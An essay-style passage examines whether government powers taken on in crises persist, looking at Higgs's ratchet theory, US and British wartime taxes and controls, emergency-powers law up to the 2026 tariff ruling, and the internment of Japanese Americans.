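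A theory based on voters' wishes also has to explain why governments stayed small for so long. Cowen argues that they lacked the technology to run a large administration until railways, telephones and broadcasting arrived, and that they soon used it to meet a demand that already existed. Durevall and Henrekson note that both countries introduced an income tax system around 1900, which raised money far more efficiently than customs duties. These changes help explain why growth started when it did, but Sweden's fastest growth came decades after the telephone and the income tax.

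### Children and pensioners

Once the state pays for schools and pensions, its spending depends on how many children and old people there are. Lindert studied social spending in 19 developed countries after the war and found that ageing was one of its main causes, but that the effect weakened and eventually reversed above a certain share of old people. He thought that Wagner's law "barely survives".

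Age structure also helps explain why Wagner's law broke down in the 1970s. Durevall and Henrekson added to their equation the ratio of people under 20 or over 64 to those in between. With this ratio included, they found a stable relationship between income and government spending in both countries from 1920 to 2006. Spending stopped rising with income in recent decades partly because there were fewer dependants for each person of working age. They admit that their choice of age groups was somewhat arbitrary. A ratio that counts children only up to 14 fits the 1950s better and the 1990s worse.

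The same forces still affect Swedish budgets. *Hållbarhetsrapport 2025 för de offentliga finanserna* (2025), from Sweden's economic research institute, Konjunkturinstitutet, projects that public spending will fall as a share of GDP over the next decade, partly because fewer children will be in school and preschool. After that, the cost of caring for old people is projected to raise it again.

But ageing cannot explain why the state took on these costs in the first place. Before 1914, when the state provided much less, the age ratio made little difference in either country. Voters and politicians first had to decide that the state would pay for schools, child care and pensions, and they could have done so because of rising incomes, an election or a war.

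### Ideas from abroad

Other countries' wars could also have led to that decision. If wars leave behind new beliefs about government, as Higgs argues, people in neutral countries can adopt them too. Swedish voters and politicians could see that other countries had raised taxes and managed their economies on a scale that few people had thought possible in 1913. If they drew the same lessons as people in those countries, the wars affected Sweden too, and comparing it with Britain would understate how much the wars made government grow.

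This is plausible but hard to test, because if the idea spread everywhere, there would be no unaffected country to compare. Sweden's timing is some evidence against it, since spending there grew fastest after 1960, at least fifteen years after the wartime example. *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure* (Gallegati and Tamberi, 2022) found three waves of expansion in developed countries since 1880, two around the world wars and a third during the long postwar boom. Demand theories explain the third wave more easily than the other two.

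Higgs's argument may hold even if Sweden had no crisis. In the comments on Caplan's post, Higgs complained that the whole discussion was disconnected from what he had claimed. Another economist, Don Boudreaux, commented that he had never read Higgs as arguing that government growth requires a crisis, only that crises are a major trigger. On that reading, Sweden is evidence that governments can also grow for other reasons.

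### Powers that cost little

All these tests measure government by its spending, which Higgs complained about. In an example from the Independent Institute, local governments stop running sewage plants and instead require every home and business to treat its own waste to a strict standard. Public spending falls, so government appears to have shrunk, even though it now regulates how every home and business treats its waste. Wagner's first reason for government growth included regulation, but economists usually test his law on budgets alone.

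Many crisis powers cost governments very little, as the American speed limit did and as renewing a declaration of emergency every year does. Demand theories can explain much of why Sweden spends half its income through the state, but they explain much less about these powers. Baumol's theory concerns the price of services, and Lindert's concerns the number of people who need them. In Meltzer and Richard's model, the voter compares taxes with benefits, so the model does not predict whether a government will give up the power to freeze bank accounts or detain people without trial.

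## Wartime taxes and price controls in the United States and Britain

During the Second World War, the American government began withholding income tax from workers' pay and set the prices of most of the things they bought. It still withholds the tax, but it had lifted nearly all the price controls by the end of 1946. Higgs's theory gives reasons why some crisis measures persist, but it is less useful for predicting which ones will. Considering who would have gained or lost from repeal helps with that prediction.

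### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divides each crisis into five stages, which Coyne lists in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* as pre-crisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality. Government is already growing at an ordinary rate when the crisis comes. It then expands suddenly, because people want it to do something and will let it act without much debate. After a period near its peak it shrinks, but it remains larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. Ordinary growth then resumes from this higher level, and the theory requires the gap between actual size and the earlier trend to last.

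Higgs wants to measure the scope of the government's authority over economic decisions. If an army doubles in size by hiring volunteers at market wages, it costs more, but that authority is no wider, because the government is only doing more of what it already did. If the government drafts the soldiers instead, its authority grows, because it has taken over a decision that used to be theirs.

### Hiding the cost of a war

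Higgs argues that governments give orders in a crisis partly to hide what their policies cost. Support for a war falls as its costs rise, and people notice a tax bill more easily than most other costs. Suppose an army needs 100,000 men, each of whom would join for $5,000 a year. Hiring them would cost $500 million. If the government drafts them and pays each $1,000, the budget shows only $100 million, and the drafted men bear the other $400 million. Steel producers bear a similar hidden cost when the government fixes the price of steel and buys it for less than they could have got elsewhere.

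Defenders of wartime controls usually argue that markets are too slow for a war. Higgs answers that the labour and materials must exist, since the government does obtain them, so the question is whether it could have bought them. He concedes that it might not always be able to, because the pay and prices needed to persuade everyone could exceed what any government can raise in tax. This concession is large because a government fighting for national survival might resort to orders for that reason alone, without trying to hide anything.

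Rationing also doesn't fit the theory well, because it reminded households of the war whenever they shopped. Higgs could reply that people can't total the inconvenience of ration books the way they can total what they pay in tax.

### Precedents and beliefs

Laws and court rulings from one crisis can support government action in a later one. In 1916 Congress tried to prevent a national rail strike with the Adamson Act, which set an eight-hour day for railway workers and in effect raised their pay. The Supreme Court upheld the act 5–4, and in 1934 it drew on that ruling when it let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures during the Depression. Higgs also traces the bank closures of 1933 to the wartime trade law of 1917.

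American labour law followed a similar pattern. In 1918 the War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, supported workers' right to join unions and bargain collectively. The board closed after the war, but Congress put nearly the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and again into the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 after the Supreme Court struck down the earlier law.

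Higgs gives even more weight to changes in belief. Coyne's summary lists three ways a government's response to a crisis changes what people think it should do. When the government lifts some of its controls, people conclude that the warnings about lost freedom were exaggerated. Those who did well under the controls come to approve of them, and officials learn to run them in ways that annoy people less. Younger people may not remember a time before the controls.

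The theory is hard to test. If the controls stay, that is a ratchet, but if they go, their removal may make people readier to accept controls next time. Testing this would require knowing what people believed before and after. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, cited a poll from soon after the September 11 attacks in which 53% of Americans thought the government was run for everyone's benefit, up from 35% the year before. But a poll taken within three months of an attack can't show that the change will last, and people can trust the government more without wanting it to do more. Higgs (2008), in *The Complex Course of Ideological Change*, acknowledged that scholars still had no convincing account of how ideologies change.

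### Income tax withholding

| Measure | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax withholding | 1943 | Still in force |
| New York rent control | 1943 | Still covers a small number of homes |
| US telephone tax | 1898 | Lapsed and returned more than once; ended for long-distance calls in 2006 |
| Most US price controls | 1942 | Ended in 1946 |
| US consumer rationing | 1942 | Mostly ended in 1945; sugar in 1947 |
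| War Production Board | 1942 | Closed in 1945 |
| British income tax | 1799 | Ended in 1816; returned in 1842 |

Before the war, Americans paid their income tax the year after they earned the money, which caused little trouble because so few people owed any. FEE's *Wartime Origins of Modern Income-Tax Withholding* (2007) puts the number of returns at under 4 million in 1939 and 50 million in 1945. Tax Notes describes the increase as only sevenfold, probably because FEE's 1939 figure leaves out people who filed a return but owed nothing. Congress added many of the new taxpayers by lowering the income at which people started to pay. The wartime cuts to the individual exemption totaled just $500, according to the tax historian Thorndike (2013).

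Many of the new taxpayers had never filed a return and might not have saved enough to pay (Tax Notes, 2024). The obvious solution was withholding, in which the employer deducts the tax from each pay packet. By May 1943, all three bills before the Senate Finance Committee (1943) provided for withholding at 20% of wages above the exemptions.

The argument was about the changeover, when people would owe tax on last year's income and this year's at the same time. Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store, proposed cancelling a whole year's tax. Congress settled on cancelling 75% of the tax for 1942 or 1943, whichever was lower, and all of it for people who owed $50 or less. Someone who owed $400 for one year and $600 for the other had $300 of the $400 cancelled and paid the remaining $100 in two annual instalments.

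Repealing withholding after the war would have reversed this problem. Workers would have kept their tax money for up to a year longer, but the Treasury would have gone without much of its revenue until the bills came due, and many workers would then have struggled to pay. Employers had the clearest reason to want repeal, since they did the paperwork. Congress had introduced an earlier form of withholding in 1913 and dropped it in 1917, the year the country entered the First World War, after employers complained. By 1943, however, employers were already deducting Social Security taxes from wages, so withholding income tax as well added less to their work.

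Critics and historians disagree about whether withholding hides the tax. FEE cites a fact sheet in which the Treasury acknowledges that withholding made people less aware of how much they paid and so made it easier to raise taxes later. Tax Notes (2022) describes nearly the opposite effect: regular deductions made income tax a visible part of working life. Both may be partly right, because workers can see the deduction on every payslip but don't have to hand over the whole sum themselves. Withholding brought in $787 billion in 2005, or 71% of federal income tax from individuals. That share reflects how much the government relies on withholding, but it doesn't measure how much less tax people would have agreed to pay without it.

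The economist Milton Friedman, who helped design tax withholding at the Treasury, later regretted building "machinery that would make possible a government that I would come to criticize", though he thought it would have happened without him. The United States might well have adopted withholding later even without the war, since Sweden stayed neutral and introduced it in 1947. Withholding is also a minor case by Higgs's own standard. He wrote that on its own it makes government more expensive but doesn't necessarily extend the government's authority.

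### Rent control and the telephone tax

Higgs gives New York's rent control as an example of a wartime power that lasted. Federal officials froze the city's rents in 1943, and New York State took over the controls in 1950. Most American cities had dropped theirs by the mid-1950s, so the war alone can't explain why New York kept them. An unusually large share of New Yorkers were renters, and they could estimate how much their rent would rise after repeal. Repeal would have helped landlords, but they had fewer votes. It would also have helped people who might have found an apartment more easily without controls, though few of them could have known it.

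Legislators also made the controls easier to keep by exempting new buildings, which gave developers less reason to fight them. The original system has shrunk as tenants have died or moved, and by the 2020s it covered only about 1% of the city's rented homes. Rent stabilisation, a separate system the city created in 1969, covers nearly a million homes. Supporters justify it by the city's housing shortage, so it is partly a response to a problem that never went away. Many economists argue that controlling rents makes the shortage worse.

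Congress first taxed telephone calls in 1898 for the Spanish-American War, charging one cent on the more expensive calls, and repealed the tax in 1902. It taxed calls again during the First World War, stopped in 1924, and started once more in 1932 because of the Depression. It then repeatedly postponed the tax's expiry, first because of wars and later because of budget deficits. The tax is often described as a Spanish-American War tax that lasted until 2006, despite the years when calls were untaxed.

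Few customers had much reason to fight the tax. At the final rate of 3%, someone with a $40 monthly bill paid $1.20, while repeal would have cost the Treasury billions of dollars a year. Large companies, which had more at stake, argued in court that the law's definition of a long-distance call no longer matched the way phone companies charged for such calls. In 2006, after losing a series of cases, the Treasury stopped taxing those calls, but the tax on local service remained.

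### The end of price control

The Office of Price Administration controlled the prices of most consumer goods during the war. Low prices helped shoppers as long as they could find the goods, but hurt producers. In June 1946 Congress passed a bill to extend the controls, but President Truman vetoed it because he thought it too weak. The controls lapsed, prices jumped, and in late July Congress restored a weaker version. When controls on meat returned, farmers kept their cattle off the market and butchers ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October and nearly all others in November, a few days after his party lost control of Congress.

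Shoppers were even more numerous than tenants, but price controls on goods ended sooner than rent control. This may be because producers could withhold goods more easily than landlords could withhold housing. Farmers could wait for a better price, and a low legal price didn't help customers once the shops were empty. Landlords could neglect repairs but couldn't easily take an occupied building off the market, so rent control kept benefiting the people already living there.

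Rationing ended quickly in the United States because supplies recovered and almost nobody gained from keeping it. Petrol rationing stopped as soon as Japan announced its surrender. Shortages lasted much longer in Britain, where the government began rationing bread after the war, in 1946, and rationed meat until 1954.

The War Production Board, which decided what factories could make and who got scarce materials, closed in November 1945. Manufacturers wanted to go back to making cars and refrigerators. Many of the board's senior officials had come from business and had companies to return to, so they had little reason to defend it. Career officials had more reason to defend their agencies. Hanke and Higgs point out that even the Department of the Interior claimed during the war to be doing "essential war work" that deserved more money and staff.

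The end of these controls fits poorly with Higgs's ratchet argument. Price control and the War Production Board were, in scope, among the greatest extensions of federal authority during the war, yet they were among the first to end. In work that Coyne quotes, Higgs attributes the revival of private investment in 1945 and 1946 partly to their removal.

Higgs's best reply is that the precedent remained. The government controlled prices again during the Korean War, and President Nixon did so in peacetime in 1971. Nixon had worked briefly in the wartime price office and disliked what he saw, so he had not learned to like controls in the way Higgs describes, but he knew that a president could use them.

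### Britain's first income tax

Britain's war with France also left it with a better method of collecting tax. William Pitt's government introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for the war. Parliament dropped it during a short peace in 1802 and restored it a year later. The new version collected some of the tax at source, before the income reached its owner, and raised almost as much money at half the rate.

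In 1816, the year after Waterloo, the House of Commons voted down Britain's wartime income tax by 238 to 201, against the government's wishes. The tax had fallen on the landowners and merchants who dominated Parliament. The government still had enormous war debts, so it had to rely more heavily on duties on everyday goods, which were paid largely by people who couldn't vote.

Sir Robert Peel restored the income tax in 1842, in peacetime, at about 3% on incomes above £150. He needed to close a deficit and wanted to cut import duties, and he proposed the tax for only three years. His law copied much of the wartime one, as Higgs's argument about precedents would predict. The lower duties gave manufacturers and their customers a reason to keep the income tax, because a government that abolished it would have had to find the money elsewhere. Gladstone planned to end it by 1860, but the Crimean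 War made that impractical. Parliament has renewed it every year since. The war with France showed that Britain could collect an income tax, but Peel's peacetime bargain of lower import duties in return for the tax probably did more to make it last.

### Taxes on the rich

The world wars also brought very high taxes on the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) attributes these taxes to an argument about fairness. If the state conscripts ordinary men to fight, people will demand that it take more from the wealthy in return. Unlike the usual case for progressive taxes, that a rich person will miss a dollar less than a poor one, this argument applies only while the state is demanding an unequal sacrifice.

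The main alternative to war mobilisation as an explanation is that poorer people taxed the rich once they could vote. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared the two explanations in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, using two centuries of inheritance taxes. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that mobilised for war with the change over the same years in countries that did not. If the top rate rose by 40 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, the method would attribute 30 points to mobilisation. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation mattered and little evidence that the vote did.

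Juliana Londoño Vélez found a similar pattern in top income tax rates, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She looked at wars in which more than 2% of the population served in the military and found that their effect on taxes continued after the fighting ended.

These high tax rates eventually fell. The top American income tax rate reached 94% in 1944 and was still 91% in 1963, but by 1988 it was 28%. Britain cut its top rate on earnings from 83% in the late 1970s to 40% in 1988. A strict ratchet does not predict these cuts, since no new crisis of comparable size had intervened to reverse the effects of the old one. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage argue that the case for compensation weakened as memories of the wars faded. In an article for FEE, Caplan concluded that such taxes will not return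 to developed countries, because wars no longer require mass armies.

Fading memories can explain a slow decline in tax rates better than large cuts within a decade. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If so, rates may have fallen later because the wealthy had recovered their resources, regardless of what voters remembered. Governments at war also needed the money, and Tchaouchev (2025) points out in *The Costs of War* that comparisons of national tax rates can't isolate why taxes rose.

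The tax on ordinary wages has outlasted the very high rates on the rich. People who paid 91% on the top part of their income had much to gain from a cut and could afford to campaign for one. Ordinary workers had less to gain, and may also have valued the pensions and schools the tax helped fund.

### Japan's wartime economy

Japan's government spent a smaller share of GDP in 1960 than in 1937, yet parts of its wartime economic system survived defeat and occupation. The economist Yukio Noguchi called this the "1940 system" and argued that close ties between companies and their banks, long-term employment and ministries' guidance of industry all owed much to mobilisation for war. Sceptics reply that some of these arrangements, especially secure jobs, owe as much to the labour disputes of the late 1940s and the boom that followed.

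Rice control is a clearer case. Under a 1942 law, the Japanese government bought rice from farmers and rationed it, mainly to feed the cities. After the shortages ended, the government used the same law to pay farmers more than the market would have, and the law lasted until 1995. Farmers would have lost heavily from repeal, and the governing party depended on rural votes.

### Higgs and his critics

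Anderson (1988), reviewing *Crisis and Leviathan*, argues that Higgs's account starts too late. The Civil War was arguably America's worst crisis, but afterwards government shrank relative to the economy, from an average of about 6% of GDP in 1869–78 to 3.8% in 1902–06. These figures show that decades of relative decline can follow a major crisis. They don't rule out a ratchet, because they start after the war and so can't show whether government ended up above its prewar path.

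In Higgs's account, earlier crises could pass without a ratchet because fewer influential people wanted one. Coyne explains that Higgs thought American elites came to favour an active government during the Progressive Era, the period of reform in the early twentieth century. This emphasis on beliefs makes the theory more plausible but weakens the role of crisis in it, since the decisive change in beliefs began before the country entered either world war.

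Anderson also suspected that Higgs sometimes mistook self-interest for ideology. In 1896 Russia proposed a cartel of wheat exporters, and the American secretary of agriculture refused with a speech about free trade. Higgs took this as a sign that beliefs strongly limited what officials would do. But American farmers could grow wheat cheaply and were taking business from Russia, so they had little reason to join.

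Campbell (1992), in *Federalism, State Action, and "Critical Episodes" in the Growth of American Government*, objected that Higgs had left out the states. Higgs (1992) disputed this in a reply of the same title. New York's rent control suggests Campbell had a point, because someone who studied only federal powers would conclude that this wartime control had ended.

Samuels (1993) raised a more basic objection in *The Growth of Government*, that Higgs's own ideology shaped his idea of what counts as government control. Laws on property and contracts also use the state's power to decide who gets what. When a city ends rent control, for instance, courts will still evict a tenant who can't pay the new rent. A defender of Higgs could accept this and still see an important difference between enforcing a rent that landlord and tenant agreed on and setting it for them. But the objection makes it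 harder to treat every repeal as a reduction in government control.

Other critics argued that government had stopped growing by the 1980s. In figures Higgs reproduces, American public spending rose only from 31.4% of GDP in 1980 to 32.4% in 1996, and the British share was 43% in both years. Higgs (2004), in *The Ongoing Growth of Government in the Economically Advanced Countries*, argued that growth had continued. He has also complained that dividing by GDP makes almost any sum look small. It does, but without some adjustment like this, any government in a growing economy would seem to be expanding.

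In 2025 *The Independent Review*, the journal that Higgs founded with David Theroux, published a symposium on the ratchet effect. The articles mostly extend his model to new subjects. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall write about nuclear weapons and also try to explain why the United States began to reduce its arsenal in the mid-1960s. Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm argue that the rivalry between the United States and China gives neither country much chance to cut back. Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March examine the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines and argue that federal support for the vaccines outlasted the emergency.

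In her symposium article in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, Novak (2025) disputes the idea that recent decades have been an age of austerity. She examines how people turn the benefits they receive in a crisis into lasting privileges, and the moral arguments they use to defend them. Her account comes closer to explaining which measures survive. New York's tenants had money at stake in rent control and could say they were protecting people's homes. Shoppers had little reason to defend meat control in the autumn of 1946, when butchers' shops were empty.

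## The 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act and its peacetime uses

In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with Germany. Later presidents used the act to control gold, limit investment abroad and defend a tax on imports. Congress restricted the act to wartime in 1977 but passed a new law for peacetime emergencies. President Trump used the new law in 2025 to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, until the Supreme Court stopped him.

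### From Germany to the banks

In 1916 and 1917 Congress passed 22 laws that let the President take control of private property for the war, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act let him regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold, and transfers of credit between the United States and other countries, but not credit transactions wholly within the United States.

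After the war, President Wilson asked Congress to repeal his emergency powers. Congress ended many of them in 1921 but kept the Trading with the Enemy Act because the government still held a large amount of seized foreign property. The law therefore survived without anyone having to argue that Germany was still dangerous.

In the last days of his presidency, Herbert Hoover considered using section 5(b) to stop the run on the banks. His attorney general warned that the legal case rested on a "shoe string". Two days after taking office, Roosevelt used the section to suspend all banking for four days. His proclamation cited the "Act of October 6, 1917" without naming it as the Trading with the Enemy Act. The country was not at war, and most of the transactions he suspended were domestic.

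Three days later Congress approved what Roosevelt had done and extended section 5(b) to any "period of national emergency declared by the President". The House debated the bill for 38 minutes without having copies of it.

The 1917 law probably made little difference to whether the banks closed. Most states had already closed or restricted their own banks, and Congress was so eager to act that Roosevelt could have had a new law within days. The amendment had a more lasting effect because it had no expiry date and let any later president activate the powers by declaring an emergency himself.

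### Old emergencies, new uses

Presidents could put the act to new uses under an old emergency declaration. In 1950 Harry Truman declared a national emergency over the Korean War. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on that declaration to limit how much American companies could invest abroad, because Britain had devalued the pound and he wanted to strengthen the American balance of payments. Other presidents used the Korean declaration for sanctions on Cuba, Vietnam and Cambodia.

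| Year | President | Emergency he relied on | What he used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Roosevelt | Banking crisis (1933) | Closing the banks |
| 1960 | Eisenhower | Banking crisis (1933) | Controls on gold |
| 1968 | Johnson | Korean War (1950) | Limits on investment abroad |
| 1971 | Nixon | Monetary crisis (1971) | A 10% surcharge on imports |
| 1976 | Ford | Monetary crisis (1971) | Export controls whose own law had lapsed |

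Richard Nixon announced on television in August 1971 that his import surcharge was "a temporary measure", according to the Congressional Research Service. He dropped it after four months. His proclamation had not mentioned the Trading with the Enemy Act, since the surcharge mainly hit America's allies. But when an importer sued, the government's lawyers relied on section 5(b) of the Act, and in 1975 an appeals court accepted their argument in *United States v. Yoshida*. The Trump administration's lawyers cited the ruling fifty years later.

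### What the Senate found in 1973

By the early 1970s, Vietnam and Watergate had made Congress much more suspicious of presidents. *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), by the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, reported that four emergencies were still in force: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's from 1950, and two of Nixon's, over a postal strike in 1970 and the monetary crisis of 1971. Together they activated some 470 provisions of federal law, which allowed a president to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel, among much else. Nobody in the government had a complete list of these provisions until the committee's staff compiled one.

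Presidents had never used hundreds of the 470 provisions available to them, so the total is a poor measure of what they did. But some provisions had very serious effects, including the law behind the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Congress had intended that law only for the Second World War.

Congress had granted presidents these powers, and the committee did not accuse presidents of taking them. Congress had usually acted during a crisis, with little debate, on bills drafted by the executive branch. Few legislators expected the emergencies to last, and the officials who drafted the bills had little reason to include a way of ending them.

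Some of the persistence was a response to a continuing danger. The committee thought Truman's emergency had lasted mainly because the Cold War made the threat of fighting seem normal. But the Cold War cannot explain why a banking emergency was still in force forty years later, or why the postal strike emergency continued after the strike had ended within days. Emergencies could also be ended, as two that Roosevelt declared in 1939 and 1941 were in 1952.

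### The reforms of 1976 and 1977

Congress had passed the banking law of 1933 in a day, but it took three years to pass the first reform. The committee, by then renamed the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), complained of the delay in its final report.

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) ended the powers that depended on the four old emergencies, effective in 1978, except those that presidents were using under section 5(b). A president who declares a new emergency must tell Congress and name the laws he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress also gave itself the right to end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses.

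In 1977, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act restricted the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and gave presidents narrower powers for other emergencies. To use them, a president has to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The law did not let presidents confiscate property permanently or regulate purely domestic transactions. The House committee that worked on it wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

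Presidents Ford and Carter signed these limits on their own office, even though those who hold a power are expected to protect it. Congress had made the limits easy to accept by leaving existing sanctions in place, including the embargo on Cuba, because it cared more about future abuses than past ones. After the September 11 attacks, Congress restored some of the power it had taken away, allowing presidents to confiscate foreign property if the United States had been attacked or was fighting. George W. Bush used this power in 2003 to take Iraqi government assets.

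### Why ending an emergency takes two-thirds

Congress needs only a majority in each house to give the President a new power, because he is usually glad to sign the bill. He has every reason to veto a bill that takes the power away, and Congress then needs two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

The 1976 act was supposed to avoid this problem. Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without giving the President a chance to veto the change. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which he can veto. If every member votes, these are the numbers needed:

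| Action | House (435) | Senate (100) | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a new power | 218 | 51 | Needed |
| End an emergency under the 1976 rules | 218 | 51 | Not needed |
| End an emergency over a veto, since 1985 | 290 | 67 | Refused |

A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) describes this as a way around Congress, which had repeatedly refused him the money. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59–41. Under the original rules, those votes would have ended it, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended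 it in January 2021. Trump declared another at the same border on his first day back in office and renewed it in January 2026.

*Chadha* cannot fully explain why emergencies last so long, because Congress did not vote to end any before 2019, even in the years when a simple majority was enough. It had little opportunity then, though, since the only emergencies declared under the new rules before *Chadha* concerned Iran, and few members wanted to lift sanctions during the hostage crisis. Since then, Congress has often ordered presidents to impose sanctions using the 1977 act. Many emergencies probably last because most members of Congress support the sanctions, and would do so whatever the voting rule.

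### Counting emergencies

The Brennan Center lists 91 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and June 2026. An update by Casey and colleagues counts 77 under the 1977 act by September 2025, 46 of them still in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 in force under all laws.

Presidents declared only four emergencies under the old law in the four decades before 1977, partly because each one covered so much. The Korean War emergency, for example, was the basis for both an embargo on Cuba and limits on investment. The 1977 act requires a president to declare a new emergency for each separate problem, so comparing the number of emergencies before and after it exaggerates how much the use of emergency power has grown.

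The evidence of growth is better for how long emergencies last and whom they affect. Emergencies declared under the 1977 act in the 1980s lasted four years on average, those declared in the 1990s lasted eleven, and those declared in the 2000s lasted fifteen. The early ones targeted foreign governments. Later presidents used the act against drug traffickers, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court, and since 2001 some orders have covered American citizens.

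But by the same count, 31 of the 77 emergencies had ended. The emergency over Nicaragua ended in 1990, soon after the government that Washington opposed lost an election, and the one over South Africa ended in 1991, as apartheid was being dismantled. In both cases, the president gave up the emergency once the reason for it had largely gone.

The Iranian emergency of 1979 shows why that does not always happen. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, largely because it provides the legal basis for settling who owns the former Shah's assets. Congress kept the 1917 law for a similar reason. A government that has frozen or seized property needs legal authority to manage it until ownership is settled, which can take decades. This is a clear case of path dependence, which can explain the persistence of these powers without an ambitious president or a frightened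 public.

The requirement to renew each emergency every year has ended very few of them, because a president only has to publish a notice. In June 2012 President Obama missed the deadline for an emergency over Russian uranium, but he declared a replacement four days later.

Emergency declarations have risen sharply since 2025. The Brennan Center's list includes eleven from Trump's first 54 weeks back in office. Between 1981 and the start of that term, presidents declared about seven every four years, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump uses emergencies as an ordinary way of making policy. In January 2025, Trump declared an emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Officials used it to stop coal plants from closing while the administration tried to block new wind farms. Diamond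 works for an environmental law centre and is a critic of the policy, but blocking wind farms is hard to reconcile with a shortage of energy. Courts seldom intervene because judges usually let politicians decide whether an emergency exists.

### The 2025 tariffs

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and used the 1977 act to announce tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most from China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and put tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all trading partners. A series of increases that month raised the rate on most Chinese goods to 145%.

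The 1977 act does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them before. The administration relied on a passage that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Several small businesses and twelve states sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts put their rulings on hold, so importers kept paying the tariffs while the case continued.

On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The government could not identify any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act's power to "regulate" covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids Congress to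 tax exports, so reading the word to include taxes would make part of the act unconstitutional.

The dispute over Nixon's surcharge was important to the case because Congress had copied the words "regulate" and "importation" from the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1977, only two years after the appeals court decided in *Yoshida* that they could cover a tariff. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that legislators would have understood the words the same way. The majority replied that one limited ruling from a lower court had not settled their meaning. Kavanaugh's point about the timing is strong, but it is hard to believe that a Congress trying to restrain presidents meant to give them unlimited power to tax imports without mentioning it.

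The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether Congress had to authorize the tariffs explicitly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and two others would also have required clear permission from Congress for any power of such economic importance. Justice Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough to decide the case. If a majority had adopted Roberts's approach, presidents would find it harder to claim new powers under other old emergency laws.

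The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs by the time the court struck them down, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump ended them the same day and within hours imposed replacements under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section, which Congress wrote in response to Nixon's surcharge, caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling also did not affect two other provisions that Trump had already used: section 232 of a 1962 act, for goods such as steel and cars, and section 301 of the 1974 act, for Chinese goods. Both require an investigation first.

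The ruling therefore left the President with other tariff powers, but removed the only one that had no limit on rate or duration and required no investigation. This was a substantial cut, because the 145% rate on Chinese goods had depended on those features. The ruling also reversed an expansion of presidential power after only a year, whereas Congress took more than forty years to undo the 1933 amendment.

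Judges can do less to stop emergency powers from persisting. They can decide whether an act authorizes a tariff, but they rarely decide whether an emergency is over. In March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, Trump renewed the emergency over the trade deficit for another year.

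## Japanese American internment and the dispute over civil liberties

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order that let army commanders remove anyone they chose from areas they designated. On the West Coast the army used it to force about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry out of their homes and into camps. About two-thirds of them were American citizens. The last camp closed in 1946, and the United States has not carried out another mass confinement of citizens because of their ancestry since. Legal scholars still disagree about whether emergencies like this one leave civil liberties permanently weaker.

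Fear of invasion cannot fully explain the internment. Japan had already bombed Hawaii, where people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population. The authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them, partly because the islands' economy depended on their work.

### Korematsu and the loaded weapon

Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to obey an army order to leave his home, and a federal court convicted him. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States*. Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented, thought the ruling would do more lasting harm than the army's order. He argued that the order would lapse with the emergency, but once the Court had found it constitutional, the principle behind it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

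On the same day, the Court ruled unanimously in *Ex parte Endo* that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The justices avoided the constitutional question and found only that nobody had authorised such detention.

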